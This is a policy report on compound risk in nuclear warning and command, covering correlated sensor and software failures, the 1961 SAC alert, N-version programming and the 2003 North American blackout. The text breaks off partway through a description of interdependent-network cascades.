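# Compound risk in nuclear command: how AI, degraded sensors and short decision times interact

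## What compound risk is, and how a nuclear warning becomes a decision

Compound risk is the risk that arises when several hazards act together and that assessing each hazard alone would miss. The idea developed in the study of floods, heatwaves and infrastructure failures, but it applies wherever one fault can weaken the safeguard against another, as in nuclear command. States with nuclear forces on alert use sensors, computers, communication links and watch staffs to tell a leader quickly whether an attack is under way, and the leader has little other information.

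In a hypothetical case, an early-warning radar is down for repair, and software uses the remaining sensors to estimate what it would probably have shown. An officer has a few minutes to judge whether the result shows an attack. Someone had reviewed and accepted each of these conditions beforehand. The radar could go offline because satellites and software would cover for it. The software could enter service because an officer would check its output. A few minutes were considered enough because two independent kinds of sensor would normally have agreed before the officer had to decide. Each judgement was reasonable when it was made, but each relied on a safeguard that one of the other conditions has since weakened.

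### Compound, cascading, systemic, convergent

Climate scientists call it a compound event when a combination of processes, such as drought and extreme heat, causes serious damage. They criticize older risk assessments for usually considering one hazard at a time, which can understate the danger when the hazards depend on one another. *What are cascading disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) uses "compound risk" more broadly, to also cover events that merely coincide, such as an earthquake during a spell of intense cold.

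In a cascading failure, one part fails and the parts that depend on it fail in turn. The standard example is the Japanese disaster of March 2011, when an earthquake set off a tsunami that led to the radiation release at Fukushima. Alexander and Pescaroli attribute about 100 deaths to the earthquake itself and at least 19,360 to the tsunami. The first event need not do much direct harm. UNISDR's *Cross-Sectoral and Multi-Risk Approach to Cascading Disasters* (2017), a United Nations guideline, treats the Icelandic eruption of 2010 as a cascade because its ash cloud stranded 8.5 million air passengers and delayed medical supplies, though the volcano did little damage on the ground.

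Systemic risk, the broadest of the terms, is the danger that trouble in some parts of an interdependent system will spread and grow until it threatens how the whole system works, often by routes nobody had identified. All these ideas overlap, since a compound event can start a cascade and a cascade can become systemic. In *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks*, Pescaroli and Alexander (2018) warned researchers and practitioners against using the words superficially or ambiguously.

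"Convergent risk" has no settled definition. Policy groups mostly use "convergence" to describe technologies that make one another more dangerous. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence*, the term means AI's capacity to amplify nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats, either because the technologies combine or because AI changes the security environment around them. Other groups cover similar ground without using the word. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, from ALLFED, an organisation that plans for global food catastrophes, groups the three kinds of risk in its title together and counts AI as a "risk factor", a stressor that makes other threats worse. For nuclear warning, it is more useful to call risks convergent only when several hazards affect the same system or decision.

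### What a shared pipeline changes

ALLFED's example is COVID-19 arriving in countries already suffering one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. Lockdowns and locusts together strained food supplies far more than either probably would have alone. Still, the lockdowns did not alter the locusts, and a relief agency could see both problems and count them.

A decision pipeline is an ordered series of stages that turns raw data into a decision, with each stage working on the output of the one before. A fault at an early stage can therefore affect every later one. Hazards in a shared pipeline can also hide each other, as well as adding to each other's burden as any simultaneous hazards do. In the invented case, if the software presents its estimate in the same form as a real radar track, the officer sees one clean picture, with no sign that a radar is missing or that the estimate is doubtful.

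The same structure can also improve safety, because each stage can catch errors from the one before. A well-run pipeline discards far more false signals than it passes on. How well it filters errors depends on how much information each stage has about the condition of the earlier ones, and on whether there is time to check.

Nuclear decisions fit this description closely. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a head of state's decision is meant to be the culmination of a process that runs through many interdependent systems, and he objects to the common image of it as a single dramatic choice. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, give a simplified example in which warning sensors report a launch, decision-support systems combine that report with other intelligence, and targeting systems draw on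 both. They expect AI to enter mainly through the warning and decision-support stages.

### The American warning chain

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to warn and give orders to its nuclear forces. Saltini and colleagues cite an estimate that the American version has more than 200 separate systems. Much of it is secret, but in 2018 the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a redacted copy of an instruction on missile warning. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, had issued the instruction in September 2011. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines the 111-page document. Hayes acknowledges that later procedures and equipment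 may have replaced those in the instruction, but argues that the basic design still holds.

The warning process begins when satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket launch, which they can do anywhere in the world. Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*, note that this can be the first sign of an attack. The sensors have to distinguish the launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the balance between catching real events and reporting false ones, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes reports that operators at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which houses the satellite control station, normally see between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, compared with hundreds in a day during recent wars.

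Correlation means deciding which reports belong to the same event and what kind of event it is. The control station fuses satellite data into event reports, and staff compare these with data from other sensors and with known launches. They also assess whether the missile's position and heading threaten North America, American forces or allies, which the instruction calls discrimination. A computer has to delete duplicate messages, because each message travels in parallel over a fast peacetime link and a slower one built to survive attack. Among the regional warning units, reporting a single missile under two track numbers is a recognised error, and the unit responsible must cancel one of the messages at once.

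The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, then decides how far to believe a report of an attack on North America. Regional commanders assess attacks in their own areas, and STRATCOM takes over if the proper command cannot make the assessment. Confidence at this stage rests mainly on dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two sensor types that rely on different physics. Satellites detect heat, while large ground radars, at sites that include Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, send out radio waves and receive the echo from the object. Sunlight on a cloud might look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it will not return a radar echo on a missile's path. How much the second report adds depends on how often each sensor errs and whether both can err for the same reason.

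Dual phenomenology differs from stereo coverage, which the instruction also requires for its best rating in regional warning. In stereo coverage, two infrared sensors view the same plume from different angles. This locates the missile more accurately and helps to identify it, but both sensors depend on heat, so a heat source other than a missile could mislead both.

The instruction treats the loss of sensors as a normal condition and grades it. Infrared and radar systems each receive a colour according to how much of a defined threat area they cover:

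| Grade | Share of the threat area covered |
|---|---|
| Green | 75 per cent or more |
| Yellow | 25 to 74.9 per cent |
| Red | Less than 25 per cent |

A commander therefore has some idea of the state of the sensors before any warning arrives, but the grades are coarse. A system can be rated green with almost a quarter of the area uncovered, and the colour alone does not show whether the launch came from the uncovered part.

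If the event still looks threatening, the commands confer. The instruction names a National Event conference and a National Threat conference, in which the NORAD centre that correlates missile and space data takes part. These conferences screen out warnings as well as pass them on. Hayes reports that in the early 1980s routine missile conferences were held more than twice as often as in the late 1970s, and conferences to evaluate possible threats four times as often, yet only six events went on to the more serious threat assessment conference. According to Hays and Mineiro, a credible warning also leads to moving the president to safety, conferring with senior leaders and working out the possible responses.

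Only the president can make the decision. According to Hays and Mineiro, the system that supports it must never permit the use of nuclear weapons without presidential authority and must always permit their use when the president orders it. Engineers call these requirements negative and positive control. A measure that strengthens one may weaken the other, since an extra check that stops a mistaken launch may also delay an intended one.

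Transmission carries the order to the forces. Everyday links may not survive an attack, so the United States keeps a second layer, the "thin-line", built to connect the president, senior officials and commanders in any conditions. It uses protected communication satellites and airborne command posts, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines at very low radio frequencies.

### How much time there is

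No released American document gives the number of minutes for each of these stages. STRATCOM does appear to measure such times. Hayes describes ten measures of effectiveness for regional warning, which concern, among other things, the delay between a sensor detecting a launch and the user receiving the report, the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology, and the time left before impact. The measures themselves are blacked out. Tables that divide the minutes between assessment and the president's decision are best read as outside estimates.

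The total time available is better known. An intercontinental missile is commonly said to take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can take far less. Every stage from warning to decision has to fit within that time. If staff spend ten minutes finding out whether a radar is working, the president has ten fewer minutes to decide, so a sensor fault can leave the president short of time even if everyone in between performs well.

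Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive. States may want this option because missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, and a state that waits may lose them. The objection is that the leader must act on sensor reports alone, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The United States also has sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and Hayes points out that these can establish whether nuclear use has occurred. But a leader who launches before the first warheads land must decide without that evidence. Shanahan says that launch on warning may compress the timeline to "mere minutes", while in other scenarios leaders could deliberate for days or weeks. A president who has the option does not have to use it, and a leader confident that enough forces would survive an attack could wait.

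### A chain with more than one purpose

The equipment at the front of the chain also provides warning in conventional wars. A short-range missile may land so soon that troops need to hear of it at once, so regional commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports in exchange for faster ones. Strategic warning, by contrast, is supposed to be unambiguous. The regional system is formally separate from the strategic one, but the same satellites and control station feed both, and Hayes concludes that a failure or wrong setting in a shared component could affect both at once. He also thinks the demand for unambiguous information may be "misleading if not delusional" as a basis for design, because real information usually arrives degraded.

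In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a regional missile report, which guards against sending one by accident. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one action. This is sensible because the reports are urgent, and it does not affect launch orders. But a peacetime assessment of the procedure describes a safer system than the one that may be running in a crisis.

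This sharing is fairly new. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, contrasts it with the Cold War, when nuclear warning systems were largely separate from conventional ones. Combining them saves money and gives commanders a fuller picture. It also gives an opponent in a conventional war a reason to attack satellites used for nuclear warning, and the side that loses them may think the attack is meant to blind it before a nuclear strike. The loss of a sensor would then seem to be part of the evidence of a nuclear attack, and an engineer's estimate of sensor reliability would not include that connection.

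### Russia and China

Russia's arrangement seems to be closest to the American one. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast, ageing systems that link hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes under a single decision-maker. China, they write, has a much simpler system and no Cold War hardware to refit, so it can bring in modern technology faster. The risks in Russia and the United States therefore probably come from old parts and awkward connections, and those in China from newer equipment with a shorter record of use.

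Much less is certain about what either country would do with a warning. Western analysts generally believe that Russia keeps an option to launch on warning, and that China, which long planned to absorb a first strike before replying, has been moving towards one. They infer this largely from official statements, exercises and visible hardware. Outsiders mostly have to guess how much agreement between sensors a Russian or Chinese commander would require and how long the consultation would last. Hayes published his analysis partly because he hoped other nuclear states would begin to disclose their warning procedures and share them with their adversaries.

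## Why separate assessments can miss the joint risk

In the hypothetical case of the missing radar, different people had approved the repair, the software and the short decision time, and nobody had to approve all three together. Most organisations handle hazards this way, and usually it serves them well. The argument against relying on it for nuclear warning has four premises:

1. The probability of each fault alone does not settle how probable the faults are together.
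2. Safeguards inside one system tend to share causes of failure, so they fail together more often than chance would predict.
3. In a decision pipeline, people may accept one hazard because of a safeguard that another hazard weakens. The two hazards together can then do more harm than the sum of what each does alone.
4. The institutions responsible for these hazards mostly assess them separately.

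If these premises are true, separate assessments can understate the joint risk even when each assessment is correct. The premise about probabilities is mathematical, but the premises about shared causes, mutual reliance and institutions are empirical and hold more strongly in some systems than in others.

### What two probabilities leave open

Suppose one engineer finds that a radar has a 1 per cent chance of being out of service at a given moment, and another finds a 1 per cent chance that the warning software has a fault. Multiplying the two figures gives the correct chance that both problems are present, 1 in 10,000, only if the faults are independent, meaning that learning of one would not change anyone's estimate of the other.

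Without that assumption, the two figures give only a range, known as the Fréchet bounds after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If the faults have probabilities p and q, then:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper bound holds because two faults cannot coincide more often than the rarer one occurs. The lower bound is usually zero, since two uncommon faults may never coincide. They must overlap only if their probabilities add up to more than 1. For the radar and the software, the joint probability can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.01. Assuming independence gives 0.0001, and the top of the range is 100 times higher.

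How much this matters depends on whether one fault is enough to cause harm. The probability of at least one fault is p + q − P(both), which cannot exceed 0.02 here, however closely the faults are related. If either fault alone would cause the harm, adding the separate figures never understates the risk, and faults that tend to coincide make a day without faults more likely. But when there is a backup, harm requires two failures, so the risk rises if those failures tend to coincide. The backup's value therefore depends on the joint probability, which neither engineer has measured. Nuclear warning relies heavily on backups, including a second type of sensor and a second message link.

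### One cause, several failures

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables two or more safeguards that people had counted as independent. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. They assume that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that strike both components at once, while the rest come from causes particular to one component. If each component fails with probability q, then:

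P(both) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 0.01 and β at 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is roughly eleven times the probability if failures were independent. Shared causes account for only a tenth of each component's failures but more than 90 per cent of joint failures.

In this model, reducing shared causes of failure can also lower the joint risk more than adding a third component. If failures were independent, a third component would cut the probability of total failure a hundredfold. If β is 0.1 and shared causes disable all three components, the probability falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Halving β, by moving one cable or giving one computer its own power supply, would almost halve the joint risk. Redundancy still helps, since the pair fails together only about a ninth as often as a single component fails, but the benefit is far smaller than multiplying the separate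 probabilities would suggest.

β is difficult to choose. Engineers estimate it from the failure records of similar equipment, or by judgement where there are few records. The simple model also assumes that a shared cause disables all the components, though a real one may disable only some of them.

In November 1961, a shared cause cut several supposedly independent lines in the American warning system at once. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, suddenly lost contact with NORAD and with the radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC's commander, General Power, could see two explanations: enemy action, or a coincidental failure of every line despite their "redundant and ostensibly independent routes". SAC alerted its bases in the United States, and B-52 crews started their engines under orders to wait for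 further instructions before taking off. Headquarters then reached a B-52 already flying near Thule in Greenland. Its crew radioed the radar station there and reported that no attack had taken place.

According to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, all the routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* instead attributes the failure to an AT&T switch in Colorado, and Disaster-Wise's *DEFCON Diaries* (2014) to a telephone technician's error at a microwave link near Colorado Springs. *4-Minute Nightmare*, a press story in the CIA's files that appears to describe the same alert, mentions two radar stations where others list three. The accounts that name a cause all place it at a single point in Colorado. But the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation and Pugwash versions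 share much of their wording and probably have a common source, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Believing that the lines were independent made the network seem too reliable and made the silence look more like an attack. Suppose two lines each had a one in 1,000 chance of being down. Someone who thought they were independent would put the chance of an innocent double failure at one in a million, so an attack would seem the more likely explanation even if its prior probability were very small. Someone who knew that both lines ran through the relay station would put the chance of an innocent double failure at up to one in 1,000 and would be much less alarmed. The bomber was a useful check because its radio link did not pass through Colorado.

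### Separately written programs that made the same mistakes

Shared relay stations and power supplies are visible on a wiring diagram. Two programs that share no equipment can still fail together if their programmers misunderstood the same thing, and a wiring diagram wouldn't show that. This matters for N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. The method should greatly improve reliability if the versions fail independently.

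*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition on a problem close to missile warning. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, judge whether the object was a threat and, if so, give the signal to launch an interceptor. Students wrote 27 versions from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another and answered their questions only by email, so that nobody could pick up a hint in conversation. To count as finished, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

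The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such unusual events would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

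One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of the same tests. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test. This pair reached the upper Fréchet bound, so the Irvine program would have been worthless as a backup for the Virginia one. Other pairs never failed on the same test, including some in which each program failed dozens of times. Nobody could have predicted from the individual failure rates which pairs would fail together.

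About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them disagree in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The common faults all involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes. Testing may also remove isolated slips but leave common misconceptions.

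The experiment has clear limits. The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. A "failure" meant an error in any of 241 results, only one of which was the launch decision. Knight and Leveson say that the finding may not extend to other programs. They claim that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing the work inaccurately.

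For decades, cost kept N-version programming mostly within safety-critical engineering. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models can now write many versions of a program for little money. A vote among those versions still depends on their failing independently, a condition that did not hold in the 1986 experiment, and models with similar training may well share misconceptions too.

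### Safeguards that rely on each other

Two faults can also be dangerous together when they have no common cause. In the missing radar example, the software team relied on officers to check the software's output against the sensors, while the sensor team relied on the software to cover the gap. If the software is faulty while the radar is down, both safeguards fail at once.

The interaction effect measures how much this matters. Let R be the chance that an ambiguous event ends in a wrong assessment that nobody corrects. Let A be a fault in the software and B a missing radar. The interaction effect is the part of the joint risk left over after adding the two separate increases:

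I = R(A,B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

R(neither), the risk when everything works, returns at the end because R(A) and R(B) each include it and the formula would otherwise subtract it twice. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Condition | Uncorrected wrong assessments per 10,000 ambiguous events |
|---|---|
| Neither fault | 1 |
| Software fault only | 3 |
| Radar missing only | 4 |
| Both | 60 |

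The software team would report an increase of 2 wrong assessments, and the sensor team an increase of 3. Adding these to the baseline of 1 gives an expected total of 6 when both faults are present. The true figure is 60, so the interaction effect is 54.

This does not yet show that the missed risk is important, because the two faults may hardly ever occur together. Averaging over all four conditions in the table gives an exact formula for the overall risk:

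Overall risk = R(neither) + P(A) × [R(A) − R(neither)] + P(B) × [R(B) − R(neither)] + P(both) × I

The two teams can supply everything in this formula except the last term, which is the probability that both faults are present multiplied by the interaction effect. Suppose each fault is present 1 per cent of the time. In a million ambiguous events, the baseline contributes 100 wrong assessments and the two separate increases add only 5. What the teams miss depends on how often the faults coincide:

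| Relationship between the faults | P(both) | Missed wrong assessments per million events |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0001 | About 0.5 |
| Shared causes, β = 0.1 | 0.0011 | About 6 |
| Always together | 0.01 | 54 |

If the faults are independent, the risk the teams missed is about a tenth of the risk they found, and leaving it out may be reasonable. If the faults have a modest shared cause, the missed risk is larger than the risk they found. Shared causes and mutual reliance therefore make each other worse, because shared causes raise P(both) and mutual reliance raises I. Bad weather could raise both at once if it disables a radar and produces data unlike anything in the software's training.

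### Why institutions assess separately anyway

A radar specialist with twenty years' experience will find faults that a general assessor would miss, and a joint assessment would be unreliable if the separate assessments it drew on were poor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), written with support from the Future of Life Institute, traces the practice of assessing risks separately to how states handled earlier dangers. For about seventy years, they treated nuclear, chemical and biological threats as distinct problems, each with its own treaties and specialised bodies. This made sense because the threats were comparatively well understood and physically contained. The report argues that AI strains this arrangement by entering several of these fields at once.

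The report uses a common formula from national security work, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Even this simple formula produces an interaction effect. If a new technology doubles both the threat and the vulnerability, the risk quadruples, but someone who adds two separately reported doublings to the baseline will expect it to triple. The report warns against taking the formula literally, because the factors also change one another. For example, attackers adapt to defences, and the consequences of one incident affect how people behave in the next.

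A shortage of expertise is one obstacle to assessing these risks together. According to *Converging Risks*, few people in public organisations understand both how a model behaves and how a military unit would use it, so the organisations depend on contractors and small groups of specialists. The armed services also test systems with different metrics, assumptions and threat models, which makes the results hard to combine even when everyone is willing. For example, a radar's monthly outage rate and a program's error rate per image cannot be combined until someone has worked out how often the two problems occur together.

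Budgets probably reinforce the division. A programme office usually has money to deliver one radar or one piece of software, and neither office may be responsible for a failure that requires both. The Federation of American Scientists says organisations often judge success by how many AI systems they field or how quickly they adopt them. A manager judged that way has little reason to pay for a slow test of their own equipment together with another office's.

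Secrecy is a particular problem in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), the report of an unclassified workshop, ranks the subject among those most "poorly understood outside of very narrow communities". There are good reasons to keep a radar's blind spots secret, but the people who know them may be unable to tell the software's testers, who need to know exactly which gaps the software has to fill.

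*Converging Risks* draws on workshops attended by more than 300 people, and much of what it reports about institutions is expert judgement. It supports the claim that separate assessment is common and hard to avoid, but it cannot show how often assessing risks separately has hidden a serious one. Much of the evidence needed to show that is presumably classified.

The same criticism can be made of work on AI in nuclear command. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* (2026), Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writes that international talks on nuclear weapons, cyber operations and outer space "remain siloed". He thinks that work on new technologies and nuclear weapons has focused too narrowly on AI in command systems. He worries more about the mixing of conventional and nuclear missions. One of his examples is Ukraine's drone attack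 of June 2025, which was part of a conventional war but weakened Russia's nuclear force by damaging more than 40 strategic bombers. Wan argues that the response could have been far more dangerous if Moscow had seen the attack as a deliberate Western attempt to undermine that force.

An assessor who studied only drones, or only warning software, would have missed that possibility. An assessment of the whole warning chain might have missed it too, because the danger began outside it, with an attack on airfields. Every joint assessment has a limited scope, and Wan's example is a reason to examine how events outside that scope could interact with the systems inside it.

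### When separate assessment is enough

The formula for overall risk also shows that a joint study would add little if either P(both) or the interaction effect is small enough, because the missed term is then small. For example, a worn tyre on a supply lorry and a fault in the warning software may well occur on the same day, but there is no need to study them together because they affect no common decision and weaken no common safeguard.

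Hardware failures caused by wear can be nearly independent. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, such independence can make redundant hardware much more reliable, but the same conclusion does not automatically hold for design faults in software. Two pumps of different ages may wear out at unrelated times, whereas two copies of one program contain the same fault from the day they are installed. There is a good case that infrared satellites and ground radars are independent as sensors because they rely on different physics, but their reports still go to the same correlation centre.

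The upper Fréchet bound is sometimes enough to assess the joint risk. If one fault has a probability of one in a billion, the probability of both faults occurring together cannot be higher, however they are connected. An assessor who would tolerate the worst joint outcome at that rate does not need to work out how the faults interact, provided the one-in-a-billion figure is sound.

Teams can also keep their assessments separate and stop relying on each other's safeguards. The software team could ask whether its error rate would be acceptable with no radar to check the software. The sensor team could ask whether the gap would be acceptable with no software to fill it. If both answers are yes, neither case for approval depends on the other team's equipment, and the two teams hardly need to share secrets. The drawback is that many useful systems would fail such a strict test, though the failures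 would identify the pairs that need a joint assessment.

### Interactions that cancel

Interactions may also reduce risk. A fault in the software that processes radar returns cannot mislead anyone while the radar is switched off. Officers who know that a radar is not working may become more suspicious of every report and demand better evidence. In such cases, adding the separate risks overstates the total. If harmful and helpful interactions were about equally common and equally large, the separate assessments might be roughly right on average.

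Helpful and harmful interactions can be equally common, but their effects are unlikely to be equally large when the separate risks are small. A helpful interaction can at most reduce the joint risk to zero. In the invented example, the separate findings predict 6 wrong assessments per 10,000 events, so a helpful interaction could prevent at most 6, while a harmful one could in principle add almost 10,000. Offsetting one large harmful interaction could therefore take many helpful ones.

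For most pairs of faults, the interaction effect is probably close to zero. But because this range is lopsided, nobody should assume cancellation without examining the particular pair.

### Whether the claim can be tested

A more serious objection is that "everything interacts" can explain any accident afterwards but can't predict one. That is a fair criticism of the general claim, but a claim that a particular software fault interacts with the loss of a particular radar can be tested. Testers can run exercises with neither fault, each fault alone, and both, then calculate the interaction effect. If it is close to zero, the claim was wrong.

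Before looking at why the programs failed, Knight and Leveson calculated how many shared failures to expect if the programs failed independently, and how large a deviation would count against independence. Their threshold was 2.33 on a standard statistical scale, and the result was 100.51. The programs could have passed, and that would have been good evidence for N-version programming.

Testing becomes much harder when the joint failure is very rare. To be 95 per cent confident that two faults coincide less than once in 10,000 events, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no coincidence. A limit of one in a billion would need about three billion. Testers can run software through large numbers of simulated events, but no watch crew can sit through that many exercises. Researchers would have to give crews difficult cases that they often get wrong, then use the results to infer how crews would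 perform on ordinary ones.

The Federation of American Scientists writes that there are few, if any, cases of AI-supported decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear conditions that could be used to validate such systems. Simulations may leave out an adversary who adapts, and a team playing the attacker in an exercise can try only the attacks it can imagine.

These limits do not favour separate assessment, because assuming that faults are independent is also a claim about the joint risk. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* examines software that must almost never fail. It concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted. An official who multiplies two small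 probabilities therefore needs evidence just as much as a critic who alleges an interaction. The official should be able to explain why the two faults would be unrelated, and the critic should be able to name the shared cause or the weakened safeguard, since there are far too many possible combinations to test them all.

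## How failures spread through coupled systems

So far, this report has covered only whether faults happen at the same time. One fault can also cause another, and the joint risk then depends on how the parts of the system are connected.

When a part stops working, its load may shift to the parts that remain. If they have little spare capacity, they fail too and pass on an even larger load. Power lines fail this way, and so might the staff of a warning centre who take over the work of one that has closed.

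A part may also stop working because it needs the output of another part that has failed. Spare capacity does not help in this case, since even a powerful control computer cannot run without electricity.

Wrong or missing information can also spread a failure, by leading people to make a mistake or leave a problem uncorrected. The equipment that produced the information may seem to be running normally. Because the failure passes through somebody's judgement, a diagram of the equipment would not show its path.

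### The blackout of 14 August 2003

All three processes contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, was responsible for monitoring several companies' networks for dangers.

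MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that calculates conditions across a grid from a limited set of measurements. Another program uses those results to work out which further loss would cause an overload. At about 12:15 the state estimator stopped giving usable results because it still counted a disconnected line as working. An analyst corrected the error by 13:00, but he had switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on.

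MISO discovered this at about 14:40. By then a line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and disconnected, and the state estimator failed again because it had no record of the change. An operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, which delayed the repair. The tools were working normally again at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

FirstEnergy lost a large generating unit, Eastlake 5, at 13:31. Shortly after 14:14, its alarm software stalled while processing a single alarm, and the control room received no more alarms. Nothing warned the operators that the alarm system had failed. At 14:41 the main server failed, and the backup server took over the program in its stalled state. The backup could have handled a hardware failure, but the fault was in the software it had taken over, and it failed 13 minutes later.

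FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about the servers and restarted the main one at 15:08. Their checks showed every process running, so they thought they had solved the problem. But the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not check with the control room. Some chart recorders there kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line, and nobody seems to have noticed.

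Three high-voltage lines supplying the Cleveland area then failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, after each touched an overgrown tree. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, and the first was at only 44 per cent of its limit. But each failure sent more power through the remaining lines. When the second line failed, the load on the third jumped from an estimated 82 per cent of its normal rating to 120 per cent.

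FirstEnergy's alarm program had frozen, and its operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. When AEP, a neighbouring utility, telephoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operators said they had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 and got much the same answer, so it dismissed correct data from its own fault recorder as a "fluke".

More calls came from MISO, customers and the Perry nuclear plant, where an operator reported that the generator might soon shut down. At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that something was "seriously sick". But at 15:56 the control room operators still believed the main trouble was on AEP's system.

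By this time smaller lines were carrying power that had travelled on the large ones, and sixteen of these smaller lines eventually failed. At 16:05:57 a fourth high-voltage line, Sammis-Star, disconnected without touching a tree. Its protective relay, a device that cuts off a line when it detects a short circuit, had reacted to heavy current and low voltage. An overload can produce the same readings as a short circuit, and similar relays on many other lines now disconnected equipment that had no fault.

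By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The affected area had 61,800 megawatts of demand, and some places in the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The cascade stopped partly because disturbances weaken with distance and partly because denser, higher-voltage networks absorbed them. It had also disconnected the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid, so it could not spread any further south or west. Most of New England then separated as well and kept its power because it could generate enough to meet its own demand.

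### Which faults the grid could have survived

The task force used computer models to work out how much each fault mattered. Several had little or no direct effect on the flow of electricity, but they removed a safeguard against the next fault:

| Fault | Direct effect on FirstEnergy's grid | Safeguard lost |
|---|---|---|
| MISO's state estimator out of use | None | Advance warning of overloads |
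| Eastlake 5 shut down | Heavier loads, within normal ratings | Spare capacity if a line failed |
| Alarm software stalled | None | Prompt notice of line failures |
| First high-voltage line lost | Remaining lines within normal ratings | Ability to withstand certain further losses |

FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before without causing a blackout. Operators who know that their alarms are out can watch the measurements directly, though this is slow. If Eastlake 5 had been running, losing the first line would not have left the grid exposed to overloads above emergency limits. The failures interacted because the state of the grid required operators to act, and the operators did not know it.

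According to the task force, cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. With such a cut, "it would have been a local Ohio problem", the investigator Silverstein said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The cut would have been about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon and about a fortieth of demand in the area eventually affected.

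Working alarms might not have led anyone to cut demand in time. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore its safety margin after it lost the first line, and the second line failed after 26. The task force thought that by about 15:46, when people began to understand the danger, even a cut of 1,500 megawatts may have been too late. Working alarms would have given the operators about 40 more minutes, but the operators had no simulator training for emergencies and no automatic system for cutting demand.

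### Two networks that depend on each other

Power stations need control signals, and the computers that send those signals need power. A 2003 blackout in Italy prompted a mathematical model of this mutual dependence, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017). Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues set out the model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), and *Nature* published the work in 2010.

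The model has two networks, A and B, each made up of nodes joined by random links. Every node in A depends on one partner in B, and that partner depends on it in return. A node works only if its partner works and if it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. A cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B stop working.
2. The losses break A into one large cluster and many small fragments. The nodes in the fragments stop working.
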